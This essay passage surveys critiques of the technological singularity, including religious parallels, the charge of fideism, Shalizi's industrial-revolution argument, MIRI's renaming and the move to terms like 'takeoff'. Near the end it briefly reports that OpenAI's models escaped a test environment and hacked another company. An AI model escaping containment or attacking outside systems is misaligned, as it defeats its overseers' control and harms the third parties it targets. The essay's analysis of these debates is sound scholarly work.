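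The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has worked out the comparison in detail. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) applies the label "Apocalyptic AI" to the ideas of Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and a few similar writers, and compares their books with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) reduces the modern pattern to four elements, which the table lists beside the ancient ones. Uploading means copying a person's mind into a machine.

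| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Apocalyptic AI |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Evil makes good people suffer | Brains learn slowly and bodies die |
| A new world | God founds a kingdom free of evil | Thinking machines spread through the universe |
| Transformed people | The faithful receive angelic bodies | People upload their minds and live forever |

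The parallel with religion is close for Kurzweil, who has called his work a "spiritual quest". Fisher and Severini report that when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered "Not yet". The parallel is much weaker for others. Good's 1965 argument involves only machines that design better machines, with no uploading or paradise. Vinge sounded apocalyptic in 1993 when he announced that "the human era will be ended", but he then asked whether people could avoid the event or guide it, a question he would have had no reason to ask if he believed God had already settled the outcome.

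Geraci also claims that widespread Jewish and Christian beliefs produced these hopes. For comparison, he points to Japan, where followers of Shinto find sacred power in man-made objects as well as natural ones, and where priests often performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. The comparison is weak evidence of a cause because the two cultures differ in so many ways. Still, the Japanese case shows that people also tell stories about intelligent machines that don't involve escape from the body.

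Singularity forecasts can resemble religion and still be true, and Geraci doesn't say otherwise. He thinks the religious content deserves public debate "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". Isaac Newton searched the Bible for the date of the end of the world, but that doesn't make his theory of gravity less accurate. The resemblance is still a reason to check some claims more carefully than others. People have wanted to live forever for as long as records go back, so a forecast that they soon will deserves more suspicion than one about the price of computer chips.

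Believers can accept the resemblance too. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) agrees that the singularity is not a religion but considers it compatible with religious views.

### The charge of fideism

In 2012, Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues argued more precisely that believers in the singularity are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. They said that rational belief in an event that is weighty, unseen and far away in time, as the miracles of Christianity are for people alive today, requires either a proof or good empirical evidence. They found neither for the singularity. They added that its believers would be fideists even if it came.

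The critics argue in part that nobody can be certain AI will ever reach the human level, because human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer. They are right that nobody can be certain. But a forecaster who gives human-level AI a 60% chance isn't claiming certainty, so the criticism fits people who announce that the singularity will come much better than people who think it might.

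In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responds to Bringsjord's related argument that ordinary computers could never build a machine of a more powerful class. He points out that a single class of computer covers every level of intelligence from a mouse's to Einstein's, so machines of that same class may be able to go well beyond Einstein. And if human brains use some natural process that computers cannot imitate, engineers could perhaps use it too.

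Vinge answered the charge of fideism and conceded a good deal. He wrote that proof is not much use outside mathematics and that nobody can run a decisive experiment on future technology, so people have to compare scenarios and watch for signs that one of them is coming true. He didn't mind a little faith among those involved. He thought entrepreneurs without it would fail less often but would also lose or delay many good inventions.

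He had already named some signs in 1998. He invented "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" to describe a world without a singularity. In that world, the power of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of hardware, so each tenfold improvement in computers adds the same fixed amount to the power of software, and ambitious software projects keep failing. He would bet on this world if programming remained strictly deterministic engineering, but would expect the singularity if programmers began to get results from powerful machines by unpredictable, biological methods. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms.

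This was a good guess, since from about 2012 AI researchers turned to neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Another of his signs, lasting unemployment caused by technology, had not appeared by late 2026. He did not hold his belief on faith alone, because he said in advance what would count against it.

Bringsjord and colleagues also proposed a milestone, a program that could write other programs from a mathematical description of a simple function. AI models can now do this, as well as much harder programming. No one has yet seen superintelligence, but there is much more evidence about how it might be developed than there was in 2012.

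### A simple story and an urban legend

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) attacks the reasoning behind the singularity and denies that technology has been accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, computers and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the spread of computers and the contraceptive pill. He attributes the sharp rise in productivity after 1750 to the spread of capitalism and its ever finer division of labour, which he does not equate with technical progress.

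Nordmann's best example of careless extrapolation is the link between brain and computer. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute through such a link, and by 2006 they could send 40, enough for five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that the links would be as fast as speech by 2020. But growth by a factor of 20 every four years would have given 320,000 bits a minute by 2018, and Nordmann jokes that the computer would then transmit thoughts before anyone had them. The extrapolation leaves out the great concentration a user needs to send each bit and how little anyone knew about which brain processes correspond to which thoughts.

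Nordmann also suggests why scientists let such claims pass. Large projects now combine so many fields that each expert has to take the others' word for a lot, and all of them want the project to win funding, so hardly anyone has a reason to object.

The story of his grandmother is a useful corrective to the idea that everything is speeding up, though the result depends on which inventions one counts. One of his readers replied by listing well over a hundred from the previous fifty years. More importantly, the objection applies only to the school that Yudkowsky called Accelerating Change. Good's argument doesn't depend on technology having accelerated in the past, because it concerns what happens once machines design the technology.

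Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, argued in *The Singularity* (2015) that the idea has the marks of an urban legend, namely slight scientific plausibility and a punch line that makes people shudder (robots will rule us). He did not call the singularity impossible, but he thought it distracts people from a nearer danger, which is that they are handing control to machines that understand nothing.

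Each step toward relying on machines makes sense by itself, he argued. Nobody does long sums by hand when a calculator is faster, and a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic program risks a lawsuit. But people overestimate how much such machines understand, and lose the skills they would need if the machines stopped working.

It is hard to call AI clueless if it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, so this part of the essay is less convincing now. The warning about dependence is still relevant, because people can also give too much authority to a very capable machine. On this point Dennett was closer than he admitted to those who fear the singularity, since they also worry about losing control.

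Dennett had made an earlier version of the complaint, naming dependence on the internet as the more important topic. Chalmers replied that this does not make the singularity unimportant. He argues that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

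In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) regrets that academics had left the subject to internet forums and popular books, perhaps because it seemed so speculative. He sets out the argument as numbered premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. After hearing an earlier talk by Chalmers, Massimo Pigliucci wrote on Rationally Speaking (2009, also carried by IEET) that it was the sort of thing that "gives philosophy a bad name", and complained that Chalmers would not define his terms. The 2010 paper does define them, and a journal then published 26 commentaries on it. By Chalmers's count, about fifteen were favourable or sympathetic and ten were sceptical, but four of the seven firmest sceptics did not really engage with the premises.

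### A singularity that ended in 1918

The statistician Cosma Shalizi objected that people were looking in the wrong direction. In Bactra's *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he argues that the singularity has already happened, that its usual name is the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. (An event's past light cone contains everything that could have sent it a signal, so the title places the singularity in our past.)

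Shalizi argues that each of the standard features of a singularity has already appeared. Technology grew exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate it. Human life changed profoundly, from ecology to habits of mind, and old limits of space and time disappeared. People merged their lives with machines. Vast, inhuman systems for processing information, which he identifies as markets and bureaucracies, appeared and kept expanding.

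Of Bostrom's three claims, Verticality fits this case reasonably well, since growth was extremely fast by the standards of 1700 and Bostrom set no numerical threshold. A mild form of Unpredictability fits too. Superintelligence does not, and Shalizi practically says so when he describes his markets and bureaucracies as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". People did all the inventing. A market can combine knowledge that no single trader has, but it cannot prove a theorem or design a better market.

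The industrial revolution was not a singularity by Vinge's definition, because it produced no superhuman intellect. But Shalizi's argument holds against every definition that doesn't require such an intellect. Under Ulam's 1958 description, for example, the industrial revolution qualifies because human affairs did not continue in their familiar form. Anyone who defines the singularity as a period of very rapid and disorienting change has to explain why the nineteenth century was not one.

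The economic historian Brad DeLong, who reprints Shalizi's post, would probably dispute the end date of 1918, because on his account it falls in the middle of the change. He divides the time since 1750 into a stage that opened up the possibilities, until 1870, and a stage that set the patterns of modern life, from 1870 to 2010.

Shalizi's example also weakens the religious objection. Someone who predicted in 1750 that people would fly, talk across oceans and see nearly all their children grow up would have sounded like a prophet promising paradise. All of these things happened, though they did not bring paradise.

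### "We cannot predict anything"

Anders Sandberg described three versions of the singularity and considered the Transcension, in which people turn into something unknowable, the most dangerous because it is so overwhelming. He complained that many discussions end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards. He wrote that this stops all further inquiry, just as "It is the Will of God" does for some believers. He added that it makes people feel helpless, because they come to see the event as all-powerful and inevitable.

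Robin Hanson wrote that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people who tried to analyse the world after the singularity. He thought the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for a great many intelligent people, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. In his reply, Vinge defended such speculation but did not rebuke them.

Neither Sandberg nor Hanson gave examples, so it is hard to know how common the habit was. It didn't end all inquiry, since Hanson, Bostrom and Sandberg himself went on to write about superhuman minds for decades. The charge is strongest as a warning against the mistake of concluding that there is no point in thinking about something because we cannot predict everything about it.

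Vinge suspected that he had taken up the subject because he hoped logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs", and he thought any thinker who denies such a bias is self-deceiving. After Yudkowsky argued in the same discussion that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge's first reaction was "Yes, yes!" He then remarked that many of the most successful ideologies have paired those two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that both claims are sometimes true, so people have to watch what happens.

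### The word goes out of fashion

In January 2013 Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The official reason (MIRI, 2013) was that Singularity University, a separate organisation in California, had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations.

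Other reasons for the name change soon appeared. MIRI's newsletter *Greetings From The Executive Director* mentions market research in which researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI (2013) also linked its new website to a shift away from "movement-building". Some readers suspected that the institute wanted to escape the old name's image, and the researchers' answers suggest that this was at least part of the reason. The agreement with the university would have forced a change anyway.

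Researchers interested in the same questions increasingly used other words. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) avoids "singularity", partly because the word had gathered almost religious associations. "Takeoff" came to mean the transition, fast or slow, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Vinge had already written of a "soft take-off" in 1998. "Transformative AI", a term the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky promoted from 2016, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Shalizi's objection does not apply to this definition, because it uses his example, the industrial revolution, as a standard of comparison.

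These words don't suggest infinity, darkness or heaven, and they can be used to ask answerable questions, such as how many months a takeoff lasts. Fisher and Severini doubt that much changed besides the vocabulary. They observe that Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied instead on surveys of experts, although many of those experts may have got their expectations from singularity enthusiasts. In one of the surveys, only 31% of the people approached replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had run.

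That is a fair criticism of the surveys, but enthusiasm should make such forecasts too early, and in mathematics, at least, experts' dates were decades too late.

Academic philosophers have mostly kept the word "singularity". Thorstad, who argues against the "singularity hypothesis", takes it to predict a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents. This definition does not involve anything infinite or unknowable.

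### The word, the forecast and the interests

Executives, above all Altman and Elon Musk, brought the word back into the news in 2025 and 2026, and its tone had changed. Vinge had used it partly as a warning, and worried that the event might destroy humanity. When Altman said in July 2026 that people were in the singularity, he called it "hugely positive" and, according to ABC News, described the visions of some rival companies as "quite terrifying". He spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company.

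Critics of singularity talk often object to different things. In 1998 McCluskey objected to the word itself, whereas Klainerman doubts that there will be a point of no return, a factual claim he would dispute whatever it was called.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the forecast, whether the event is called a singularity or a takeoff. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that even very capable AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They would be wrong if AI transformed most industries within a few years.

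According to Fisher and Severini's summary, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that techno-optimism and the transhumanism it supports owe less to science than to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. Singularitarianism is one of the seven movements they group under the acronym TESCREAL. A more accurate forecast would not answer their criticism, because they object to who is choosing the future and for whose benefit.

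Accusations about motives also come from the other side. The investor Marc Andreessen has suggested that some executives who warn about AI hope for regulations that would protect them from new competitors. Both accusations could be true of some people, but neither is evidence about whether AI research will speed itself up. Motives matter most when a claim rests on the speaker's word alone. Several outsiders reanalysed the loss curve that OpenAI published in November 2026, but they had no way to check its chief executive's announcement that the singularity had arrived.
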